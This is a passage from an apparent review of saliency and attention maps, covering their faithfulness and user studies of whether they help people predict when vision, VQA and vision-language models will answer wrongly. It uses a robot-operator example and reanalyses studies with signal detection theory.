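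In the image experiments, each input was a single pixel, whereas an operator cares about whole objects. The theorem extends to groups of inputs, but the experiments did not measure how often a map of a trained network would mislead someone about an object such as a mug. The theorem also doesn't cover Grad-CAM or attention maps, which are not complete, but this doesn't make them reliable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. This separate limit may be relevant to images too, because neighbouring pixels are usually correlated.

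Running the model again can recover what the attribution leaves out. To test whether one input matters, Bilodeau and colleagues try $n$ random values within a distance $\delta$ of its current value and check whether any of them changes the output by more than $\varepsilon$. If the output can't change faster than $L$ per unit of input, the test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

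With $L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, five runs of the model give a sensitivity of 92%. Varying ten pixels together would take roughly 20,000 runs for a similar result, because the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For the robot, it would take far fewer runs to treat the mug as one unit, hide it in the camera image and see whether the planned movement changes. That is a narrower question than whether the mug matters, but it is often the one the operator has.

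### Changing the game to test the map

Atari games are good for testing claims based on saliency maps, because researchers can edit the scene and see what the software playing the game does. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) first reviewed how other researchers had used saliency maps of such game-playing agents. They found 46 claims in 11 papers. Forty of these proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. One claim was that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear what observation could prove this wrong.

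Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of their own, based on maps of trained agents. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks, and a gap through the wall lets the ball reach the bricks at the top. The map highlighted the gap, which fits a popular belief that agents learn to aim for it. If they do, the gap should stay bright wherever it is. When the researchers moved the bricks sideways, the gap became brighter on one side and dimmer on the other. Moving the paddle and ball as well did not restore the pattern. The brightness depended heavily on location, so it was poor evidence that the agent had learned to recognise gaps in general.

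In Amidar, a maze game, the saliency map highlighted the displayed score almost as strongly as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues suspected that the agent used the score to keep track of its route. To test this, they ran versions of the game in which the displayed score reset to zero at intervals, showed random numbers, stayed frozen, or counted down. The agent did worse to varying degrees, so the score did influence it. But in all four versions, the score's brightness on the map over time stayed close to the original pattern. The map highlighted something the agent used but gave almost no indication of when the agent would play worse.

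The third explanation was that the agent watched for nearby enemies, because enemies in Amidar seemed to get brighter on the saliency map as they approached. Over 1,000 frames, brightness was at most weakly related to distance. When Atrey and colleagues deliberately moved the five enemies, the correlations between brightness and distance were between −0.06 and 0.04, so viewers had largely imagined the pattern that prompted the explanation.

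Three examples from two games can't show how often claims based on maps are wrong, and Atrey and colleagues chose behaviours that looked interesting or were already popular. Their method is also useful outside games. The claim "The robot has mistaken the mug for the bowl" is as vague as the claim about the diver until someone says what would count against it. If the robot has made that mistake, its reach should follow the mug when the mug moves and change when the mug disappears. If the robot still reaches for the same spot, the explanation was wrong, even if the saliency map highlighted the mug.

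### Agreement with radiologists

Researchers often compare a map with an outline a person has drawn around the correct object. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) used such outlines to compare seven saliency methods with radiologists on ten common findings. Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'* reported that all seven methods consistently did worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind the radiologists on findings that were small or had complex shapes, and it located findings better when the model was more confident.

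These results measure how well a map marks the place where a person would look for the finding (localisation), not how well it shows what the model used (faithfulness). If a model recognises a collapsed lung by the tube that doctors insert to treat it, a faithful map would highlight the tube and score badly against the radiologists' outline of the lung. A map that highlighted the lung would score well and hide the problem. The poor scores could therefore come from bad maps, from models that used the wrong evidence, or from both. The link with confidence is also ambiguous, because a less confident model may have relied on other parts of the image.

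Localisation is valuable in itself for a doctor who wants to find the disease. It also matters to an operator who needs to tell the bowl from the mug, and the difficulty with small findings suggests that small objects may also be hard to localise. But a saliency map's agreement with an outline can't show that the model used the outlined region.

A test of the model's own behaviour can give a very different ranking. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* showed the model progressively more of each chest X-ray, starting with the regions a map ranked highest, and measured the model's predictions. A higher score means the highest-ranked regions did more to support the prediction.

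| Map | Score |
|---|---|
| Guided integrated gradients (a variant with a different path) | 0.735 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.711 |
| Random mask | 0.683 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.594 |

Grad-CAM scored below a random mask although its heat maps looked more focused, so the study advises caution with the score. A focused appearance is only evidence of plausibility, which makes it a weak reason to distrust the result. A better reason is that an X-ray with most of its area removed looks unlike any of the model's training images, so the output may change simply because the image is strange. Sundararajan and colleagues had raised the same concern about tests that alter pixels.

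### Tests on vision-language models

Recent studies have applied similar tests to the vision-language models on which many robot policies are built. *Saliency-R1* (2026) used two of them to evaluate its own saliency method on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model. The deletion test removes the most salient pixels first and measures how quickly the model's original answer becomes unlikely. The insertion test adds the same pixels to a blank image and measures how quickly the answer becomes likely again. On three sets of 1,000 images, the method matched or beat six others, including Grad-CAM, raw attention and attention rollout. The gain was modest. On one set, its deletion score after removing 5% of the pixels was about 5% lower (better) than the next best method's.

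*Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) found a much larger effect with a model that has a special component for locating visual evidence. The model answered 83.8% of questions correctly on V* Bench, a test about small details in large images. Hiding random regions reduced this to 77.7%, while hiding the same number of regions that the component attended to reduced it to 36.5%. The attended regions mattered, but hiding the small object that a question is about would hurt almost any competent model. A separate object detector might have picked out the same regions without access to the model's computation, so the test can't fully distinguish a map that reflects this computation from one that only predicts where the answer is.

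The effect was smaller in ordinary models. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Hiding the 30% of image patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 percentage points, but the concentration of attention had almost no correlation with whether an answer was correct (0.001 over 3,090 examples). *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) also found attention necessary but a poor guide to correctness, though it adds little independent evidence because it examined the same three model families. Much larger models may behave differently.

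These findings are compatible, because a faithful map can mark regions that a model relies on whether its answer is right or wrong. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) found that models often attended to the right evidence in their deeper layers and still answered incorrectly. Highlighting that evidence in the input improved the answers, which suggests that the models had attended to useful evidence but failed to use it. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes cases in which a model attended to the right region but gave it the wrong attribute in its text.

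Current tests therefore support using some maps to find regions that influence an answer, if someone has tested that method on the model in question. The tests don't show that any one method is best in all cases, and they cover models' answers in words, not robot movements.

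## Can people tell from an attention map that a model will answer a question wrongly?

Visual question answering (VQA) is the closest well-tested case to an operator watching a robot. A VQA model gets a photograph and a written question and replies in a word or two. Like a robot told to "put the bowl on the plate", it has to match words to parts of an image. The image classifiers in many other user studies don't have to do this. In a typical experiment, people see the photograph, the question and sometimes a map, and predict whether the model will answer correctly. The experimenters hide the model's answer because people who see both the photograph and the answer can usually check the answer without a map. Participants are therefore in a similar position to an operator at the start of a robot's run, before the arm's movement shows its target.

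### Maps that made no measurable difference

Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, tested the predictions of 280 people, recruited online, about a visual question answering (VQA) model from 2016. Each person was given one of seven questions, such as "What color is the umbrella?", and saw it paired with 100 photographs. The first 50 were for practice and the last 50 were the test. Some people predicted whether the model would be right, and others predicted its exact answer from a list of 1,000.

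Without maps or feedback during practice, people correctly predicted whether the model would answer correctly 62.66% of the time. Always predicting that it would be correct would have scored 58.29%. Telling people after each practice item whether the model had been right raised their test accuracy by 13.09 percentage points. When people had to predict the model's exact answer, feedback raised their accuracy from 21.27% to 51.11%. They had learned how the model tended to behave, for instance that it was bad at counting.

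Chandrasekaran and colleagues then added one of three displays: attention maps over the image and the question's words, Grad-CAM maps, or bars showing the model's confidence in its top five answers without naming them. They tested these displays with feedback, without feedback, and during practice only. None made a statistically significant difference. The experiment could have missed a small effect from the maps, because its 280 participants were spread over many conditions. But it easily detected the effect of 50 rounds of feedback, so it would probably have detected a benefit of that size from the maps too.

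The maps did seem to contain information about failures. Chandrasekaran and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict when the VQA model would fail. A network that used the question and general features of the photograph was right 65% of the time. When a Grad-CAM map replaced the photograph's features, accuracy rose to 73.14%. These networks learned from far more examples than any participant saw, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues warn against comparing them with people. Still, the higher accuracy with Grad-CAM suggests that the maps differed between right and wrong answers in ways people didn't notice or couldn't interpret.

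One participant commented of the model, which the researchers had named Vicki, that looking at the right spot "doesn't always mean she will guess correctly." When the researchers tried the task themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the maps that weren't there, much as viewers of the Amidar maps thought that enemies grew brighter as they approached.

### A gain when the model was wrong

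*A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (Alipour, Schulze and colleagues, 2020) reported a more favourable result with a model design from 2017. The study divided 90 people equally into six groups. One group saw no explanations. The others saw an attention map; an attention map they could redraw; a map that highlighted whole objects; a mixture of boxes, text and diagrams; or everything together. People worked for up to an hour and made 10,513 predictions in total. After each prediction, they saw the correct answer and the model's top five answers.

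In a study by Alipour and colleagues, people who saw explanations predicted whether the model would answer correctly more accurately than the control group did, but the difference was significant only for the model's wrong answers (p < 0.0001, against p = 0.061 for right ones). Wrong answers matter most to an operator looking for mistakes. The paper shows the accuracies only in a bar chart, so the size of the gain is hard to state.

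There are also reasons to doubt that attention maps produced it. The paper reports only one p-value for all the groups combined, and some displays included scene descriptions written by human annotators, which could help people regardless of what the model attended to. The statistical test also treats every prediction as independent, although each person made dozens or hundreds of them. This tends to make p-values too small.

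Several differences between the two studies could explain why they disagree. In Chandrasekaran and colleagues' 2018 study, each person saw the same question 100 times, so feedback alone could teach them most of what they needed to know about the model. Alipour and colleagues used 3,969 different image-question pairs and left out yes-or-no and counting questions, so knowing the model's habits helped less and a map may have helped more. They also gave feedback throughout, so people could keep checking their reading of the map against the result. Chandrasekaran and colleagues report only overall accuracy. If maps helped people spot failures but made them doubt more of the correct answers, the two effects could have cancelled out.

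People were poor judges of whether an explanation helped them. Before each prediction, participants rated how helpful the explanation was. Higher ratings went with more accurate predictions when the model was right, but with less accurate predictions when it was wrong. Seeing every kind of explanation at once didn't raise accuracy further, and some participants said in interviews that there was too much information or that the displays contradicted one another.

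Two related experiments with different tasks also had positive results. In one of them, *Multimodal Explanations* (2018), people who saw textual or visual explanations were better at guessing whether a model had answered correctly than people who saw none. Participants also saw the correct answer, but not the model's. This makes their situation more like that of an operator, who knows which object they meant, but it also makes the task easier than in the other studies.

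Alipour, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA*, asked people to rank four types of question by how well a model handled them. For a model based on BERT, the correlation between people's rankings and the true ranking ended at 0.921 with attention maps and 0.611 without. For an older model, it ended at 0.805 with maps and 0.757 without, which was not a significant difference. Each group had only ten people, and without maps the BERT group did worse than the older model's group, so an unusually weak control group may account for part of the large gain. Even if the gain is real, ranking types of question is different from predicting that a model will answer a particular question wrongly.

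### Why people trust a map that marks the right place

In *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021) investigated why attention maps had helped so little. Their VQA model was a small transformer with four layers of twelve heads each. They made its attention map by the common method of averaging the attention on each part of the image over all heads of the last layer. Workers who saw only the image and the question were right 57.18% of the time when predicting whether the model would answer correctly. A separate group who also saw the attention map were right 56.87% of the time.

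To find out how people were using the model's attention maps, Ray and colleagues compared the maps with existing human attention maps, which record where people looked to answer the same questions. They defined a map's relevance as its rank correlation with the human map, where 1 means that both maps rank the image's regions in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. People more often predicted that the model would be right on sets of questions with more relevant attention maps.

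Average relevance was almost the same when the model was right (0.32) as when it was wrong (0.31). This suggests that models don't usually fail because they attend to the wrong place, so checking where the model attended, though sensible, is not a reliable way to spot wrong answers. In one example, the model was asked "What kind of truck is this?" about a photograph of a dump truck. The attention map highlighted the truck, but the model answered "pickup". A viewer could see from the map that the model had found the truck, but not that it had misidentified it.

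An operator using the same rule could catch a robot that wrongly attends to the mug, but not one that identifies the right object and misunderstands the relation or destination.

### How an error map works

Ray and colleagues proposed a second heat map, the error map, to show where the model is likely to make mistakes.

They first trained a second network, called a justifying module, to predict whether the VQA model will fail. The module takes in features of the image and the question, the VQA model's attention weights, and the scores the model gives to its possible answers. It compresses each of these into 96 numbers and combines them into a single probability of failure. Training it requires no new labels, because the VQA model's answers can be checked against the correct answers already in the VQA dataset.

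They then applied Grad-CAM to the module's failure score. The resulting map shows which regions raised the score for "this answer will be wrong", whereas an ordinary Grad-CAM map shows which regions raised the score for an answer like "pickup".

Finally, they displayed the error map beside an attention map. If both maps highlight a truck, the model is attending to the truck but may well misinterpret it. If the attention map highlights the truck but the error map highlights a patch of sky, there is less reason to worry.

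Error maps separated right from wrong answers better than the original attention map did. Their average relevance was 0.28 when the model was wrong and 0.209 when it was right. The difference is still small, so a viewer would often see a misleading error map.

Ray and colleagues also tried two replacements for the original attention map. One came from the single attention head whose relevance best separated right from wrong answers. The other came from the justifying module, after it was trained to imitate human attention. This second map was more relevant than any other, but its relevance was nearly as high for wrong answers (0.54) as for right ones (0.57). The training had made the map more plausible but not much better at revealing mistakes.

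### Better judgement or more suspicion?

Two more groups of workers saw an error map together with one of the new attention maps. Their overall accuracy was 60.00% and 60.13%, about three percentage points above the 57.18% of the group with no map. The abstract reports an expected improvement of 30%, but the paper doesn't show the calculation. The three-point gain is about 5% relative to the no-map group's accuracy, and about 40% relative to that group's margin over the 50% expected from random guessing.

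Overall accuracy also mixes two abilities, catching wrong answers and leaving right answers alone. Someone who calls 80% of all answers wrong without looking at them will catch 80% of the failures, but only by doubting 80% of the correct answers too. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists use to study perception, separates the ability to tell two cases apart from the general tendency to raise an alarm. Its sensitivity measure is

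$$d'=z(\text{hits})-z(\text{false alarms})$$

A hit is a wrong answer that the person calls wrong, and a false alarm is a right answer that the person calls wrong. The function $z$ turns a proportion into a position on a standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For the person who calls 80% of right answers and 80% of wrong answers wrong, the two terms are equal, so $d'$ is 0.

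Ray and colleagues don't report $d'$, but their accuracies for right and wrong answers are enough to calculate it. Without a map, workers caught 49.31% of wrong answers and accepted 64.02% of right ones, so they doubted the other 35.98%. This gives

$$d'=z(0.4931)-z(0.3598)\approx-0.02-(-0.36)=0.34$$

| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers doubted | Overall accuracy | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
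| No map | 49.31% | 35.98% | 57.18% | 0.34 |
| Original attention map | 49.56% | 36.84% | 56.87% | 0.33 |
| Best attention head and error map | 60.42% | 40.47% | 60.00% | 0.51 |
| Human-like attention and error map | 55.06% | 34.79% | 60.13% | 0.52 |

The original attention map barely changed sensitivity. Both displays with error maps raised it by about the same amount, though it remained low. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, someone with a $d'$ of 0.34 who is shown one right and one wrong answer would pick out the wrong one about 60% of the time, compared with about 64% for a $d'$ of 0.51 or 0.52.

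The display with the best attention head raised the share of failures people caught from 49% to 60%, but it also raised the share of right answers they doubted from 36% to 40%. With the same sensitivity and only 36% false alarms, they would have caught about 56% of failures, so roughly four of the eleven points came from people being more willing to call any answer wrong. People who saw the display with human-like attention caught fewer failures than those who saw the best head, but they raised slightly fewer false alarms than people who saw no map.

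How much false alarms matter to an operator depends on how often the system fails. About half of the answers in these tests were wrong. If only 10 out of 100 were wrong and people raised alarms at the same rates, they would catch about 5 failures and doubt 32 correct answers without a map. With the best attention head and an error map, they would catch 6 and doubt 36. People would probably become less suspicious as they learned that failures were rare, but then they would also catch fewer of them.

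The gain in sensitivity is also uncertain. For each of the two displays, the difference from the group with no map would be between two and three standard errors if every prediction were independent. But five workers judged each pair of image and question, so the true uncertainty is larger. The groups also seem to have judged somewhat different items. The averages imply that the model was right on about 54% of the items for the group with no map and 47% for the group with the best attention head. $d'$ corrects for this difference in the share of right answers, but not for differences in how hard the questions were.

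### Is it the picture or the prediction?

The justifying module predicted with about 70% accuracy whether the VQA model would be right. People who saw its output as an error map were about 60% accurate. A text warning that the answer was probably wrong might have helped them more than the map did, since anyone who followed it would have been right about 70% of the time on similar questions. Ray and colleagues didn't test this. They also had no group that saw one of the new attention maps without an error map, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the error map.

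A map that only predicts whether a model is right can be mistaken for an explanation of its answer. Ray and colleagues score attention maps with a statistic that measures how clearly relevance differs between right and wrong answers. The original attention map scored 0.4 and the best attention head 3.87. An artificial map they made without using the model's attention scored 14.51. It showed a bright spot in the centre of the image when a module predicted that the model would answer correctly, and random noise when it predicted a wrong answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a heat map like this, which looks sensible only when the model is right.

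Ray and colleagues say they aim for helpfulness rather than faithfulness. Unlike the artificial error map, a genuine one gives some hint of where the problem lies, but it marks the region that influenced the module's prediction, and that region may not be what misled the VQA model. An operator who saw the bowl highlighted would have a reason to stop the robot, but would have to guess whether to correct the object, the relation or the destination.

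An experimenter could separate the two explanations by giving one group the module's prediction as a number and another group the same prediction as an error map. If the groups did equally well, the map would be no more useful than the number for deciding whether to accept or reject an answer. It might still help people decide how to correct the answer, which these VQA experiments didn't measure.

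### What has changed with newer models

All of these user studies are at least five years old, and their models chose from a fixed list of at most a few thousand answers. Current vision-language models write free text, answer a much wider range of questions and make different mistakes. There seem to be no preprints from 2025 or 2026 in which people see a current model's attention maps and predict whether its answers are right.

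Studies of the newer models suggest that the rule "relevant attention means a right answer" would still mislead people. *Seeing but Not Believing* found that in four families of models, attention often falls on the right evidence even when the answer is wrong. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended to the relevant details of altered pictures, such as animals with three legs, but still gave the wrong count. The paper suggests that memorised knowledge overrode the visual evidence. A heat map would show a viewer that the model was attending to the legs, but not that it would report the usual number.

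A map's sharpness is no better as a warning sign, because it had little to do with correctness in the models that Mann and colleagues tested. They also trained classifiers to predict correctness from summaries of the attention, such as how scattered it was, but these were right only 52 to 55% of the time, barely better than chance. A more elaborate classifier that used all 32 layers of one model did better, ranking a right answer above a wrong one about 73% of the time. But a simple classifier that used the model's internal vectors at a single layer did so about 96% of the time. If that advantage holds for other models and harder questions, a warning based on internal vectors would probably be better than a heat map at showing people when to doubt an answer.

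The closest recent user study, *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025), also tested scores instead of maps. Participants judged answers from vision-language models without seeing the image, as a blind user might have to. They read the question, the model's answer and its written explanation. Some also saw a score that combined other models' checks of whether the details in the explanation were in the image and whether the explanation ruled out the alternative answers. On one set of questions, the score raised people's accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and reduced overreliance by 15.4 points. A random score didn't help in the same way.

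People did about equally well whether the screen described the score as a check on visual details or just as the AI's confidence. They did better with scores that tracked correctness more closely. This fits the suspicion that error maps helped because of the prediction behind them, but doesn't confirm it, since people who can see the image have more information and may gain less from a score.

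## What do user studies of saliency maps show overall, and why are the maps misread?

Only a few of the experiments on whether saliency maps help people use visual question answering. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies from 52 publications. Nearly all were experiments in which people used maps from real image models to perform a task, such as classifying an image or predicting the model's answer.

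### Benefits, costs and null effects

In 47 of the studies, researchers compared people's performance with and without a map. Of these studies, 55.3% reported that maps improved performance, 29.8% that they worsened it, and 70.2% that they had no effect. The shares add up to more than 100% because one study can report all three results. For example, a study might find that maps help people when the model is wrong, hurt them when it is right, and make no difference to their speed.

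These percentages count studies, so they don't show how much maps help. A gain of one percentage point counts as much as a gain of twenty, and a benefit in one condition counts as much as a benefit in all of them. Null effects are particularly hard to interpret. If maps gave a small benefit in every study, and each study had a 30% chance of detecting it, about 70% would report no effect. Müller also warns against reading much into the percentages. She didn't exclude studies with weak methods, and only 52.9% of the 68 reported any statistical analysis of people's performance, so some of the reported gains and losses in performance may be due to chance.

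Müller also left out studies of text, video and simulated maps, so none of the experiments resembles an operator watching a robot move. She had to exclude studies in which people searched for a target, because they didn't separate the effect of the map from the effect of the AI's advice. This exclusion is unfortunate because older research on visual inspection found that correct highlights consistently help people find things. Most of the participants were laypeople, and more than half of the studies used Grad-CAM.

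### Judging the AI and judging the image

Müller separates tasks about the AI, such as predicting its answer or judging whether it is likely to be right, from tasks about the image, such as naming a bird with the AI's help. Saliency maps helped more often in tasks about the AI, mostly when the AI was wrong. In tasks about the image, they helped only when the AI was right.

This makes sense, because people need different things from the map in the two kinds of task. A map can show someone checking an AI whether it used the wrong part of the image. Someone looking for a disease in a medical image needs to know where to look, and the map helps only if the AI found the right place. Müller describes an experiment by Sayres and colleagues (2019) in which maps made doctors more accurate when a disease was present, but led some of them to diagnose it when it was absent.

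The evidence for this pattern is weaker than it looks. Müller's review cites five studies for tasks about the image, but elsewhere lists two of them as tasks about the AI. In several tasks about the AI, maps did not help people deal with the AI's mistakes.

As with the error maps for visual question answering, part of this pattern could come from people trusting the AI more or less overall, rather than getting better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. So a report that maps helped "when the AI was wrong" means little without the result for when the AI was right.

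Even the same instruction can lead to different results. According to Müller, Colin and colleagues (2022) asked people to predict a classifier's answer in three experiments. Maps helped when the classifier relied on a bias in its training data and when it correctly distinguished two similar kinds of leaf. They didn't help when the classifier often confused two similar species of fox, probably because the maps looked almost the same whether it was right or wrong.

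Saliency maps may be most useful when an image is easy for a person but hard for the AI. Müller reports that Yang and colleagues suggest people assume an image is as hard for the AI as it is for them, and that a map can correct this assumption. Their maps helped most when the AI misclassified familiar images. The robot's table is such a case, since any operator can tell a bowl from a mug.

### Accepting or rejecting a label

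Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, ran an experiment resembling an operator's decision to stop a system or let it continue. They showed 320 laypeople a photograph with a classifier's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Müller counts this as a task about the image, but counts a very similar one, in which people also accepted or rejected a classifier's prediction, as a task about the AI. An operator's decision involves some of each kind of task.

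Some participants also saw a Grad-CAM map, or a map from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the limited set of pixels that best supports the label. Others saw a map from a salient-object detector, which marks the most prominent object in a photograph without using the classifier. A final group saw the three most similar training photographs with the same label. About half of the participants judged varied photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, and the rest judged dog breeds.

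The classifier labelled about a third of the photographs correctly and made ordinary mistakes on another third. The rest were adversarial images, which Nguyen and colleagues had altered almost invisibly to make the classifier fail. The table gives people's average accuracy over all three kinds.

| Shown with the label | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
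| Confidence and Extremal Perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Confidence and salient-object map | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Confidence and three similar photographs | 76.08% | 57.20% |

On ImageNet, accuracy with each of the three maps was within about 1.5 percentage points of accuracy with the AI's confidence alone. On dog breeds, people who saw Extremal Perturbation maps or similar photographs did significantly worse than people who saw only the confidence. Accuracy with Grad-CAM was one point lower, but the drop was not significant, so only one of the two map methods significantly hurt accuracy on dog breeds.

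All five groups in the dog task scored lower than the roughly 67% they would have got by rejecting every label, because two thirds of the labels were wrong. The participants didn't know how many labels were wrong, and most knew little about dog breeds.

People did about as well with the salient-object map as with Grad-CAM, even though the salient-object map contains no information about the classifier. If Grad-CAM had helped people understand how the classifier reached its label, they should have done better with it.

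The results for ImageNet look better without the adversarial images. Nguyen and colleagues weighted the remaining photographs by how often each kind occurs in the full collection. People who saw only the classifier's confidence were right 84.79% of the time, and people with heat maps did better, reaching 88.77% with the best one. A rule that accepts a label whenever the confidence exceeds a threshold scored 80.79%. The salient-object map also beat this rule by at least six points, so part of the gain may come from drawing people's attention to the main object. On ordinary dog photographs, the rule scored 81.14%, and people scored lower with or without heat maps.

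### A map that gives the answer away

Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, tested whether better maps help more, using an artificial map designed to be as helpful as possible. They recruited 43 people with some machine-learning experience, excluded one, and divided the rest among seven groups.

In one task, participants compared two models meant to detect buses and trains. Im and colleagues had trained one on correct labels and the other on photographs in which cars, vans and trucks were labelled as buses or trains instead. Participants mainly had to say which model was more likely to be right about a given photograph. The artificial map marked a vehicle if a model had detected a bus or train, and something else if it hadn't, so comparing the two models' maps always revealed the answer. In the other task, participants predicted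 whether a model would change its answer when part of a photograph was blurred. The artificial map for this task gave a good general idea of the model's behaviour but wasn't enough to answer every question.

Some groups saw maps only with the 32 practice examples, and others also saw them during the test. SmoothGrad, one of the two real methods, averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image.

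| Map | When people saw it | Choosing the better model | Predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad | Practice only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| SmoothGrad | Practice and test | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM | Practice only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Grad-CAM | Practice and test | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Artificial | Practice only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| Artificial | Practice and test | 75.6% | 68.1% |

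None of the maps made a statistically significant difference, but this is weak evidence that maps don't help. With about six people per group, a map would have needed to raise accuracy in the first task by roughly 17 percentage points to be significant, even if every answer were independent. The artificial map's gains of 8 and 11 points when people saw it throughout could be real. SmoothGrad gave both the best and the worst score for choosing a model, and with groups this small it is hard to tell whether the difference comes from the timing or from the people in each group.

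Surprisingly, participants still got about a quarter of the answers wrong even though the maps revealed every correct answer. The rule behind the artificial map was simple, but participants had to work it out for themselves, and Im and colleagues found that participants interpreted the map very differently. Five of the 12 people who saw it noticed that one model was reacting to cars, compared with one of the six who saw no map, but noticing this didn't reliably lead them to choose the right model for each photograph.

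### Predicting a classifier's mistakes

Müller covers three other experiments that tested whether maps help people understand what a classifier is doing. Shen and Huang (2020) asked people to work out which wrong label a classifier had given a photograph. They showed Grad-CAM, Extremal Perturbation and SmoothGrad maps together, and people did worse with the maps than without them. The maps hurt performance when the wrong class looked similar to the right one, or when the classifier had relied on the background. They made no difference when the classifier had picked a different object in the photograph or attended to only part of the right one.

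Of these, a classifier that picks a different object is most like a robot that mistakes the mug for the bowl, and a map ought to show this clearly. But the participants had to name the wrong label the classifier had chosen, which is harder than noticing an error. An operator could stop the robot without knowing what it had mistaken the mug for.

Folke and colleagues (2021) got a more encouraging result using natural adversarial images, which are unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. Maps helped people predict the classifier's mistakes, and helped more with these photographs than with ordinary misclassified ones. But the maps made people's predictions worse when the classifier was right. People may have learned something from the maps, or they may just have become more suspicious of the classifier.

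Kim and colleagues (2022) developed HIVE, a method for testing visual explanations on people. In one task, participants saw a photograph with maps for four possible classes and had to choose the right class. The classes had neutral names such as "class 1" so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. They generally did better than chance, but not for every combination of map and correct or incorrect prediction. Müller points out that this is a weak test because only the maps distinguished the four options. The maps in HIVE could also lead people to accept wrong predictions.

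*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment comparing maps from three methods: Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, and LIME, which alters parts of an image and marks the sections that affect the output most. The analysis covers 166 people, nearly all graduates in information or communication technology. Each participant saw maps from only one method. For each of 12 classes, participants looked at three photographs with maps, estimated how often the classifier was right about that class, and predicted which of six further photographs it would label correctly.

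| Map | Average error in estimated accuracy | Photographs predicted wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18 percentage points | 37% |
| Guided backpropagation | 20 percentage points | 39% |
| LIME | 21 percentage points | 40% |

Grad-CAM was significantly better than LIME on both measures, and better than guided backpropagation for estimating accuracy. But the differences are small, and nobody worked without a map, so we can't tell from this experiment whether any of the maps helped. The error rates are also high. The similar network that Nguyen and colleagues used labels 73% of ImageNet photographs correctly. If this classifier did about as well on the photographs in the test, someone who always predicted success would have been wrong only 27% of the time.

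Kares and colleagues also scored the maps with seven automatic measures, including deletion and insertion tests. Guided backpropagation did best on four of them, but people judged the classifier more accurately with Grad-CAM. The three groups reported about the same trust and satisfaction, so neither the automatic measures nor the questionnaires would have shown which map was most useful.

### When knowing the place is enough

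Saliency maps have the clearest benefits in tasks where people mainly need to know where something is. In two publications that Müller cites, people who were shown maps as feedback while learning to tell similar categories apart did better on a later test. Once learners know which part of the image to look at, they can see the difference for themselves. Knowing where to look doesn't help someone estimate age from a face, because people already know to look at the wrinkles but don't know how to judge age from them.

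Location also matters in chess. Puri and colleagues (2019) gave experienced players maps that marked important positions on the board. One kind of map helped them a lot, but two others made them play worse because those maps highlighted too few positions or too many. Players could miss something important when a map left it out.

The area a map highlights is only useful if it differs between right and wrong answers. If a classifier confuses two species of fox, the map is likely to cover the fox whether the label is right or wrong. But when a classifier labels a photograph from its background, the map may highlight an area the viewer doesn't expect. This is why maps have done well at revealing certain biases, although they don't always help, as Shen and Huang found that they did harm with background features.

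Viewers also have to know enough to interpret the location a map highlights. Heat maps were associated with better decisions on ordinary ImageNet photographs, which often show familiar objects, but not on photographs of dog breeds that most participants couldn't identify.

Studies disagree partly because they compare maps with different things. Maps look useful when compared with guessing, as in HIVE, but less so when compared with the same information without a map. If people with maps outperform the AI alone, that doesn't prove the maps helped, because in some studies people also beat the AI without maps or with deliberately uninformative ones. Researchers who have invented a new kind of explanation often use ordinary saliency maps as the baseline, and Müller warns that they may design the test to favour their own method.

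### How people misread the maps

People often mistake a map that highlights a sensible region for a sign that the answer is right, as they did with the dump truck that a model misclassified as a pickup. Müller cites five studies in which maps made people agree with an AI more often without making them more accurate. In one of these, by Cau and colleagues (2023), people agreed more often with the AI's low-confidence predictions and less often with its high-confidence ones.

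Nguyen and colleagues found that explanations tended to make people accept more wrong labels for adversarial photographs of dogs. The heat maps often covered a large part of the dog's body without singling out a feature that distinguishes the breed. Such a map could fit either the right breed or the wrong one, but it looks like support for whichever label the classifier gave.

Distorting a saliency map usually doesn't make people less accurate, which suggests that they don't learn much from its details. In an experiment by Chu and colleagues (2020) that Müller reviews, people estimated ages equally well with normal and distorted maps. Maehigashi and colleagues (2023) found that well-placed, easily interpreted maps could be a disadvantage, because people agreed with the classifier whether it was right or wrong.

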